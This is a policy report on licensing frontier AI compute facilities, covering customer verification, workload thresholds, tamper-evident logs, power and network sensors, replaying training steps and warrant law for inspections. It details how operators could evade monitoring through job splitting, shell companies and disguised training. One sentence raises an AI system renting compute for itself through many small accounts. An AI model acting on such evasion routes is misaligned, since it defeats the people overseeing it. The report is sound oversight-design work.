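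For the most advanced models, the rule also limited outgoing data. Companies had to store the weights on dedicated devices and cap each connection at the rate its legitimate purpose required. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only returns a model's answers. This was more practical than a single fixed cap because it allowed public chatbots. Read literally, though, the six-month test applied to each connection separately. For a one-terabyte model, ten connections at 0.4 megabits per second would each pass the test, but together they could leak the weights in 23 days.

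Later export approvals have also carried security conditions, but with less public detail. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers that could show adequate security procedures. These conditions are mainly meant to keep chips from prohibited users, and they do not apply to data centers in the United States.

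The federal government can put conditions in leases for data centers on federal land without a new licensing law. President Biden tried this in a January 2025 executive order that offered federal sites for AI data centers and set some security requirements, which the Institute for Progress called insufficient against sophisticated attackers. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

In early 2025, IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts if companies invested in strong security. IFP argues that a company that spends heavily on security on its own may fall behind its rivals, even though a theft would also harm the public. The faster permits and financing would make that spending worthwhile for the company.

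IFP's proposed conditions start with existing standards, including FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's strictest cybersecurity certification for contractors. IFP admits that these standards would not stop the most capable attackers, so it also wants intelligence agencies to help design sites, screen staff and protect shipments. The main weakness is that companies could turn the proposal down, and those that already have enough electricity would have little reason to accept. A license would bind every operator in the country, so careful operators would no longer be at a disadvantage, although some operators might move abroad.

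### Can a commercial site reach SL5?

There appears to be no reliable public estimate of the cost of SL5, but IFP's figures give a sense of scale. IFP puts the capital cost of a data center with Nvidia's older H100 chips at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. At that price, a site with 36,000 chips costs about $1.6 billion, and each 1% spent on extra security adds $16 million. If the finished site stood idle awaiting approval, it would lose about $34 million a month. Slow approvals could easily cost an operator more than the added security, which is another reason to settle the design early.

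Thiergart and colleagues think that companies can be ready for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they start now, and want them to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The researchers do not know whether private vetting can be good enough, whether anyone can secure long-distance links against states, or whether software will ever reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. The last is a research problem that money alone will not solve.

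Whether SL5 is feasible also depends on what the site does. RAND assumes that commercial models must be available online, which makes isolation difficult. The SL5 draft allows no public access, and its main example is a company using AI to automate its own research. This rules out data centers that serve the public, though a training cluster could conceivably operate without public access.

If a developer trains a model at an SL5 site and then copies the weights to an ordinary data center to serve customers, the model is well protected only until release, because a thief will target the less secure site. A license would therefore have to base a facility's required security level on the most dangerous model it holds, and prohibit the operator from sending that model's weights to any site with weaker protection. For a few models, this might mean no public release until ordinary data centers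 become much more secure.

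## Customer verification and reporting of large workloads

A well-guarded facility can still train a dangerous model for a paying customer. A customer verification condition would require the operator to identify its large customers, report some of their jobs to the licensing authority and turn some customers away. Microsoft suggested this in May 2023. Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the details later that year in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, US cloud companies had no obligation to check who was renting their most advanced chips.

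### The procedure

The operator first identifies the customer. A company that wants a large amount of computing power supplies its name and registered address, proof of incorporation, and a list of directors. It also names its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The operator checks these details against government registries.

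Next, the operator screens the names against restricted lists. In the United States, these include the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive certain US technology. Egan and Heim add warning signs that don't depend on a list, such as unclear funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than leading models use.

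Above a threshold of total computing, the operator also asks what the customer wants the chips for and whether it will rent them to anyone else. The operator then watches for signs that the answers were wrong, for example if a customer said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.

Finally, the operator reports the customer or refuses service. Refusal suits clear cases, such as a customer that is on a prohibited list or will not name its owners. Weaker signs, such as a director's former employer, call for a report because they prove very little. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes intermediate steps. The operator could limit a customer's access to chips while the authority investigates, or withhold chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run.

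These checks should be cheap because few customers need so much computing power. Banks, by contrast, have to check millions of people, and US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold at the level of GPT-4, which only a handful of models had then reached. That threshold would now cover many more customers. By common estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which a cluster of 100,000 chips can perform in about six days.

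### When a customer crosses the threshold

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already have most of the numbers they need to calculate when a customer will reach a threshold:

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% utilization. It reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

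Egan and Heim recommend warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, which in this case would come after about 14 and 23 days. If the customer has not passed the checks when it reaches the threshold, the operator cuts off its access. This should rarely happen, since anyone who wants thousands of chips normally has to negotiate with a sales team well in advance.

The operator may not know the utilization. If it assumes 100%, it will calculate that the customer reaches the threshold in less than 12 days, so the license condition needs to specify which utilization figure to use. It also needs to specify the numerical precision, because many chips run at least twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

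A customer's total computing use gives only an upper limit on the size of any one job. The same 29 days of computing could train one huge model, train 20 smaller ones, or answer questions from chatbot users. To tell these apart, the operator needs to know something about the work.

### What an operator can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six of them. They found that operators already collect much of the information they would need.

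| Data | What it can reveal | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
| Chip type, number of chips, hours rented | Maximum computing used | Hardly at all |
| Power use, network traffic between machines | Whether the job resembles training | Yes, but the job will probably run slower |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | A better estimate of the job's type and size | Yes, but the job will probably run slower |
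| Code, training data, model settings | What the customer is building | Operators normally can't see this |

In 2024, a large training run used tens of thousands of chips at a nearly constant rate, with regular traffic between the chips and little to the internet. Software can learn to recognize such patterns. In one test on data from more than 3,000 jobs, a program identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved.

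Heim and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to commercial data centers, where hardware and software vary much more. Even an error rate of 5% may be too high. If an operator had 1,000 large jobs, of which ten were frontier training runs, a program that was wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 of the other jobs. The operator would therefore have good reason to question a flagged customer, but little reason to cut off service on the flag alone.

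The pattern has also become less distinct since 2024. Developers now devote much of their training to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores. To an operator, producing those answers can look much like serving users. A written declaration from the customer would help, because the operator would then only have to judge whether the readings fit the job described.

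### Splitting a job among four providers

A customer can avoid a per-provider threshold of 10^26 FLOP by dividing a job of that size equally among four cloud companies. Each company supplies 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 25% of the threshold, so none reaches the 50% warning level or has to ask what the job is for.

Training at several sites at once requires constant exchanges of data, so the customer would probably run the four parts one after another. It would rent 100,000 chips from the first company for about a week, save the partly trained model, copy it to the second company and continue there. A strict cap on outgoing data would obstruct the copying, but ordinary rental sites are unlikely to have one.

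Some bank customers break up cash payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. US law makes structuring a crime, and a licensing law could also make it a crime to split up computing workloads to avoid reporting.

Detecting a workload split among several operators requires adding up the computing bought from each. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies share information, but note that antitrust law may restrict this between competitors. It would be simpler for each licensed operator to report to the authority, which could add up the computing bought by companies with the same beneficial owners.

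Pooling works only if operators report customers whose use is well below the main threshold. If they report everyone who uses more than 10^24 FLOP in a year, a customer would need at least 100 operators to hide a 10^26 FLOP job. But 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so the authority would receive reports on many ordinary businesses. It also couldn't tell from the pooled total whether a customer ran one divided job or four unrelated ones, so it would still have to ask the customer. The total would omit computing bought from unlicensed sites or abroad.

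### Attempts to make it law

The first federal effort covered only foreign customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify these customers' identities, to combat cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

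California's SB 1047 would also have covered domestic customers. It applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 chips at the speed used above. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, source of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The required information did not explicitly include beneficial owners. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the AI safety law he signed a year later, places its main duties on developers and has no such rules for cluster operators.

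Since then, Congress has concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. In December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* named three chip bills that leaders had agreed to add to the annual defense bill, and this one was not among them. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

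A weaker bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require it, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The operators that most need oversight would be the least likely to report voluntarily.

Commerce acted without Congress, issuing an interim rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies that are based, or have parent companies, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its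 calculations. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already provide more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

The rule makes chip suppliers responsible for ensuring that foreign data centers check their customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data center will not provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company, so the company cannot avoid it just by using a middleman with a clean record.

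This threshold measures the capacity a customer can use at one time, so a data center can check it before signing a contract. It is also far lower than a 10^26 FLOP threshold, which 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach at 40% utilization. However, the rule adds up capacity only across linked data centers. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators might stay below the threshold at every one.

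The rule may not survive a legal challenge. Commerce had held since 2009 that providing computing power is not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A licensing law could settle the question of authority and would also cover American customers at American sites, whom the rule was not written to check.

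### Shell companies, resellers and stolen accounts

The 25% ownership test is easy to avoid on paper. Five partners with 20% each all fall below it, and the operator has to name them only if it can show they have substantial control. Egan and Heim hoped a new US rule requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury would help, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025. An operator can hire investigators, as banks do for risky clients, and the authority could arrange searches of intelligence files, since there are few very large customers.

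A reseller hides its own customers from the operator. This matters because Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips turned to data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A license condition could prohibit operators from supplying resellers unless the resellers do the same checks and pass on the names of large users. Nvidia has a cruder rule, refusing to sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Under this rule, a company with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese firms, about 65 times the Commerce threshold.

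Stolen accounts are a smaller problem at this scale, because a thief would struggle to order 10,000 chips without speaking to anyone. The greater danger is that an attacker takes over part of a cluster that an approved customer already rents. Identity checks would not detect this, but comparing the jobs being run with the customer's declaration might.

An AI system could also rent computing power for itself through many small accounts. Egan and Heim raised this possibility in 2023 and suggested requiring every large customer to be a genuine legal entity. Small accounts would need at least a basic identity check, which fits their suggestion of light checks for everyone and full checks above the threshold.

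### Privacy

Customers have good reasons to keep their work secret, especially from a cloud company that builds competing models. Confidential computing would keep their code and data from the operator but would not hide the number of chips or the hours rented, so the threshold formula would still work.

Other checks are more intrusive. Screening customers for "significant ties" to a country of concern could lead operators to reject people because of their nationality or where they studied. The condition should define which ties matter and give customers a way to challenge a refusal. To protect trade secrets, customers could send detailed declarations straight to the authority and tell the operator only the type of job and the expected number of chips and hours. How long operators keep customer records also affects privacy.

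### A facility whose only customer is its owner

Many of the largest clusters belong to companies that train their own models on them. These sites have no outside customer to identify and no contract or invoice to compare with what the owner reports. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. Egan and Heim also think covering in-house computing could be desirable, but say it would probably need new legal authority.

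For an operator's own workloads, a declaration to the authority could replace the customer's statement of purpose and the invoice. Before starting any job expected to exceed the threshold, the operator would tell the authority what it planned to train, how many chips it would use and for how long, and which manager was responsible. Each month it would account for all chip-hours at the site, including idle time, so that it could not simply leave a job out.

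The 50 MW training cluster with 36,000 chips would take about 80 days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, which gives the authority time to react. In a 30-day month, the site has about 26 million chip-hours available. If the operator declared only 18 million but the electricity meter showed the chips running at nearly full load all month, about 8 million chip-hours would be unexplained. That is enough for roughly 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or a ninth of the 10^26 threshold.

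Because a declaration can't replace a second company with the power to refuse, the authority would have to take on that role, for example by requiring operators to wait for its acknowledgment before starting a declared run. The totals also wouldn't expose an operator that reported the right number of chip-hours but lied about their purpose. To catch that, the authority would need its own readings of power and network traffic, or a tip from an employee. Egan and Heim suggest paying whistleblowers, as the United States already does for tips about money laundering.

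## Record retention and tamper-evident logs

Comparing declared chip-hours with electricity meter readings, as in the 50 MW example, works only if the operator still has both sets of figures and has not changed them. The licensing authority therefore has to decide which records the operator must keep, for how long and in what form.

| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Chip inventory and movements | Is every chip the operator bought still at the site? |
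| Job allocation | Which customer or team used which chips, and for how long? |
| Power and network readings | Did the chips behave as the declared jobs would suggest? |
| Staff access | Who could have reached the chips or model weights on a given day? |
| Customer files | Who was behind a job, and what did the operator check? |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, and when did the operator find out? |
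| Shutdown tests | Could the operator have obeyed a halt order on that date? |

Cloud companies already use some of their records for billing and detecting fraud, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they also use these records to report each customer's total FLOP to the US Commerce Department twice a year, after checking the figures against the chip-hours they billed. This check would catch honest mistakes, but an operator that writes both sets of figures can make them agree.

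### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect any later change or deletion. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 32-byte hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an operator that gives the authority a record's hash can't later substitute a different record undetected.

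The simplest log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

Each log entry's hash depends on the hash before it, so changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. If the licensing authority holds the latest hash, the operator can't rewrite an old entry unnoticed. But to check one old entry, the authority has to recompute every hash from that entry onward, which is slow for a large log.

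A Merkle tree avoids this. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) defines each hash above the bottom row as H(left hash, right hash).

The following example uses a toy hash function simple enough to work by hand. Suppose four jobs used 12, 25, 31 and 48 thousand chip-hours. The function hashes an entry by multiplying it by 7, adding 3 and keeping the last two digits. It combines two hashes by adding 3 times the left one to 7 times the right one and again keeping the last two digits. The last column shows what happens if the operator later changes the third entry from 31 to 13 to hide 18,000 chip-hours.

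| Hash | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 87 | 87 |
| Entry 2 | 78 | 78 |
| Entry 3 | 20 | 94 |
| Entry 4 | 39 | 39 |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 07 | 07 |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | 33 | 55 |
| Root | 52 | 06 |

If the authority received the root 52 before the change, it can detect the change because the new root is 06. The operator can also prove that the third entry was 31 without showing the other three entries. It gives the authority the 31, the hash of the fourth entry (39) and the combined hash of the first two (07). The authority calculates 20, then 33, then 52, and compares the result with the root it already has.

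The toy function is easy to cheat because it has only 100 possible results. An entry of 131 also hashes to 20, for example. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible results, far too many for anyone to find a match by trial and error.

Proving that an entry is in a log of four takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a billion entries (about 2^30), the proof takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log is yesterday's with new entries added and nothing removed.

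Tamper evidence depends on someone other than the operator holding a copy of the root, because an operator with the only copy could change an entry and recalculate the whole tree. Sending the authority a root every hour would take only about 280 kilobytes a year. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a design for smart devices with hourly trees and an outside notary that issues receipts for entries. A compute facility's customers could keep a similar receipt for each job.

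The operator might also keep two logs and show one to the authority and the other to its customers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, treats showing everyone the same contents as a separate requirement. The authority could enforce this by publishing the roots it receives, so that customers can check their receipts against them. The technique is mature, and the Certificate Transparency standard already uses Merkle trees to audit the certificates that identify websites.

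### Unaltered, complete and true

Hashing shows only that nobody has altered a record since the operator sent out the root. The log may still be incomplete, because a job the operator never entered leaves no trace in the tree. An entry may also have been false from the start. If the operator wrote 13 when the job used 31, the root protects the false number. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) acknowledge this about their own system for checking training.

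The authority can check whether a log is complete by comparing the chip-hours it records with the total expected from the chip inventory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would issue a verifiable receipt for the data each chip processes. A chip could sign its reports with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Altering a report would then invalidate its signature, and a gap in the reports would show that a chip had gone unaccounted for.

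Most of this hardware does not exist yet. Nvidia's chips do have built-in counters for measures such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second without slowing the chip, and recognized training with about 98% accuracy. But the operator's own software reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could invent the figures or replay old ones. Several researchers have therefore turned to sensors that the authority would own.

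### Outside sensors

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Using 930 five-second recordings, their software distinguished between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates to a model with ordinary use of it. The software detected this disguise 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update.

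Software that learns to recognize known disguises for AI training may miss new ones, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this method caught all 188 hidden training sessions he scored, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But an operator could defeat it by training while the authority made its reference recordings. Mixing 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one type of concealed training and caused no false alarms.

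False alarms are also a problem at scale. At the same rate per chip, a site with 36,000 monitored chips would produce roughly 98,000 false alarms a day. The authority would have to monitor only a sample of chips, or respond only when many chips raised an alarm together. A large training run should affect thousands of chips at once, so the second approach looks promising, but nobody appears to have tested it.

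One meter for a whole building would be much easier to install and guard. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way also needed roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result. All the power data was simulated, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work at a real site.

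Recognizing training is easier than measuring how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the same researchers calculated how much hidden work an operator could fit within a plausible electricity bill. As long as the machines have spare time, the limit is:

hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

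The operator can run the declared job more efficiently than the authority expects and use the saved electricity for a secret one. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave an upper bound on the hidden work of 1.16 times the machine's capacity for the declared type of work. The bound can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use faster 8-bit numbers. It may be higher than any real schedule can reach, but one tested schedule could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity.

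With the tightest restrictions, such as letting the authority rerun the declared work, the worst case fell to 0.059. If that fraction held for the 36,000-chip site, the operator could still hide up to 6.7 × 10^25 operations a year, or two-thirds of the 10^26 threshold. Power readings can therefore expose an operator that fails to declare most of its work, but not one that hides a few percent.

Network sensors offer another check, because hidden work is of little use to outsiders unless its results leave the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes sealed devices that record random samples of the traffic between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves the data center. The authority would keep the hashes and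 the operator would keep the data. The authority could later pick some hashes at random and ask the operator to produce the matching data and repeat the work behind it.

If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, no matter how large the log is. Nobody has built the device yet, and it would not detect a secret job whose results stayed inside the facility.

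### Repeating part of a training run

A job's declared size and timing may be accurate while the description of the model is false. To check the description, the authority can have part of the training repeated. Training changes a model's weights in steps, each of which follows from the previous weights, the data and the settings. Anyone with all three can redo a step and compare the result.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early proposal for enforcing AI rules using tamper-evident records. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would read the hashes from randomly chosen chips and ask for a transcript that explained them. If 1,000 of a site's 36,000 chips had taken part in a hidden run and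 saved a hash during it, checking 82 chips at random would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

Shavit's scheme needs chip software that the operator can't alter, and a record of chip sales so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. It was a design, not a working system. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rated the logging of weights on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

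*Hawkeye* (2026) explains that repeating the calculation may not give exactly the same result, even if the developer is honest, because AI chips round numbers and add them in an order that can vary. If the authority accepts small differences, a dishonest developer can hide small changes among them.

Xia and colleagues instead made the calculations run in a fixed order. In their tests on models with about 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. Fixing the order made training 13% to 50% slower for the 7-billion-weight model, while the hashing and record-keeping added less than 1%. The checker needed the same type of chip and the same software as the original run.

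The researchers then planted three deceptions in a 100-step run. After the developer sealed the log, the checker chose ten steps at random and found one that was falsely logged as leaving the weights unchanged. Separate checks aimed at the other two deceptions caught them. The random choice must come after the operator has sent out the root, because otherwise the operator could tell the truth about only the steps it knows the authority will check.

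Random checks catch large lies much more reliably than small ones. Repeating 10 of 200 training steps gives a 5% chance of picking a false step if only one is false, and a 41% chance of picking at least one if ten are. If the developer trained a different model from the one it declared, repeating almost any step would reveal it. A developer that tampered with a few steps, perhaps to plant a hidden behavior, would probably escape detection.

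Checking the steps that look most unusual helps only sometimes. In one comparison, it cut checking time by 49% to 67% when the developer had changed the training speed, but increased it by 38% when the developer had skipped updates.

No published test of checking a training run by repeating part of it comes close to frontier scale. Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would occupy 1,000 chips for about 29 days. The authority could repeat far less than 1% and still have a good chance of detecting large-scale falsification, but repeating even one training step of a model spread across 100,000 chips also requires a large cluster. For now, a license could require operators to keep everything needed to repeat parts of a few large runs, but it should not assume that the authority can do this routinely.

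### How long to keep each record

Existing and proposed rules set retention periods ranging from two years to the life of a license. They include the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) rules for US brokers, the NRC's rules for nuclear plants, and two abandoned or unfinished proposals for cloud companies.

| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US banking rules | Customer identity | 5 years after the account closes |
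| SEC rules | Main account ledgers | 6 years |
| SEC rules | Many orders and messages | 3 years |
| NRC rules | Visitor registers | 3 years after the last entry |
| NRC rules | Receipts of nuclear material | While the plant holds the material, plus 3 years |
| NRC rules | Required records with no stated period | Until the license ends |
| Commerce's proposed cloud rule of 2024 | Foreign customers' identity | 2 years after last use or closure |
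| California's vetoed SB 1047 | Cluster operators' checks on customers | 7 years |

Keeping customer files for five years after the customer's last job seems about right. Two years is too short because uncovering a shell company's real owner can take longer than that, and banks already manage to keep their customer files for five.

Operators should keep the records of large training runs longer than those of smaller jobs, because a model may cause harm years after its training ends. Ideally, an operator would keep its job logs and declarations until five years after the developer withdrew the model. But a company that only rents out chips won't know when that happens, so a fixed ten years for runs above the reporting threshold would be simpler. Five years should be enough for smaller jobs.

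As with nuclear material, the authority wants to know where each chip went. An operator should keep a chip's record for as long as it has the chip and for five years afterwards, since a resold chip can keep working elsewhere. It should also keep staff access records for five years after a person's access ends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's three-year retention period for visitor records is too short here because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed for years. Incident reports and shutdown test records take up little space, so the operator can keep them until the license ends.

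Power and network readings take up much more storage. An operator could keep the detailed readings for 90 days, long enough for the authority to check the monthly totals and ask questions, and keep one-minute averages for five years. If the authority opened an investigation, the operator would have to stop deleting anything relevant to it.

Cost is rarely a good reason for shorter retention periods. Recording nine counters a second from 36,000 chips produces about 82 terabytes a year at 8 bytes per reading. That fits on three hard drives costing about €1,500 in total, at the early 2026 price that Cankaya and colleagues use. Recording every chip's current in as much detail as Kimpson did would take about 450,000 terabytes a year and €8 million in drives. That is about half a percent of the site's estimated $1.6 billion cost, but most of the data would never be useful.

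Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a center with 100,000 chips would need at most €22.5 million of drives to store a year of outgoing data. The authority would need a further 200,000 terabytes to store the hashes, though far less if the data were hashed in larger batches.

### Keeping the records secret

A thief who stole the job logs would learn how many chips each developer used and when it was training a new model. A foreign intelligence service could use staff records to decide whom to approach. The greatest risk comes from the intermediate copies of a model kept for repeat checks, because the later copies are nearly as valuable as the finished model. Records that contain model weights therefore need the same level of security as the model.

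Keeping fewer copies reduces the risk. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer sends out a Merkle root for each stage of training, learns which segments the verifier has chosen at random, and deletes the rest. Nobody can check the deleted segments later, even if new suspicions arise. For the largest runs, the authority should draw some extra segments in advance and have the operator keep them sealed.

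Hashes can also leak information. A log entry with a customer's name and a number of chips has few plausible values, so someone with the hash could hash each plausible entry until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, within a month, one specialized chip could guess a typical piece of AI-generated text up to about seven words or word fragments long.

The operator can fix this by adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Xia and colleagues use 256 bits. This also lets the operator delete old personal data without breaking the log. The operator destroys the entry and its random number but keeps the hash, which then reveals nothing about the entry, and the tree's root stays the same.

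Operators, rather than the authority, could store the detailed records, since a central archive covering every licensed facility would be an obvious target for spies. The records would be encrypted and kept on site, with a backup at another equally secure location. The decryption key could be split among the operator, the authority and a court, so that any two could open the files together. This would prevent the authority from browsing the files in secret and the operator from blocking access. The operator could still destroy the files, but the authority would have the root hashes as evidence that they had existed.

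Disclosure could then depend on how serious the authority's doubts were. The authority would routinely receive only the hourly roots and monthly totals. If the totals did not add up, the operator would have to show the entries for that period and prove that they belonged to the original log. If the authority had doubts about what a job had trained, the operator would repeat selected steps on machines that both sides trusted, and the authority would learn only whether the results matched. The authority would need a court order to read a customer's code or training data.

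## Inspectors' right of entry and what they would check

Records can't show whether the chips on an inventory are in the building, so the licensing authority also needs to send inspectors. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and the courts apply it to businesses as well as homes.

### The warrant rule for workplaces

In September 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing company in Pocatello, Idaho. The agency had chosen the company through its selection process, without having received a complaint. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, but the inspector had none. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Barlow, objecting that the safety law gave field officials almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when.

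The warrant the Court required is fairly easy to get, because inspectors don't need evidence of a violation. They can instead show a judge that the agency chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often it inspects each type of workplace. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise. But the warrant must define the scope of the search, which the Court stressed especially for documents.

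This rule would suit compute facilities well, because there are few of them. The authority could publish a plan to inspect every site a set number of times a year, draw the dates at random and get a warrant for each visit.

### The exception for closely regulated businesses

Some industries have so much government oversight that their owners can expect little privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court applied this exception to a Brooklyn junkyard where police had found stolen vehicles during an inspection without a warrant. Such inspections must pass three tests:

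- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- The regulation needs inspections without warrants in order to work.
- The law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners what inspections cover and limiting the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

An industry does not need a long history of regulation to qualify for warrantless inspection. In an earlier case about mines, the Court said it would be absurd if inspectors always needed a warrant to enter a nuclear plant just because the industry was new. This is the best argument for allowing warrantless inspection of frontier compute facilities.

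The exception for closely regulated industries has since narrowed. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. The Court said it had recognized only four such industries (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) and that hotels posed no comparable danger. Unless the exception applies, a business must be able to have a neutral party review a demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. Rory Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to restrict its earlier doctrine.

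Lower courts have reached different results. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld warrantless searches of a massage business. But the Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), about a Kansas kennel that trains bird dogs, shows that the exception to the warrant requirement can be hard to meet. The court considered four factors, which a frontier compute facility would meet only in part.

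| Factor | A frontier compute facility |
|---|---|
| History of inspections without warrants | None |
| Extent of regulation | High, if Congress adopts a full license |
| Similar rules elsewhere in the country | None for operating licenses |
| Danger to the public without regulation | Potentially great, but disputed |

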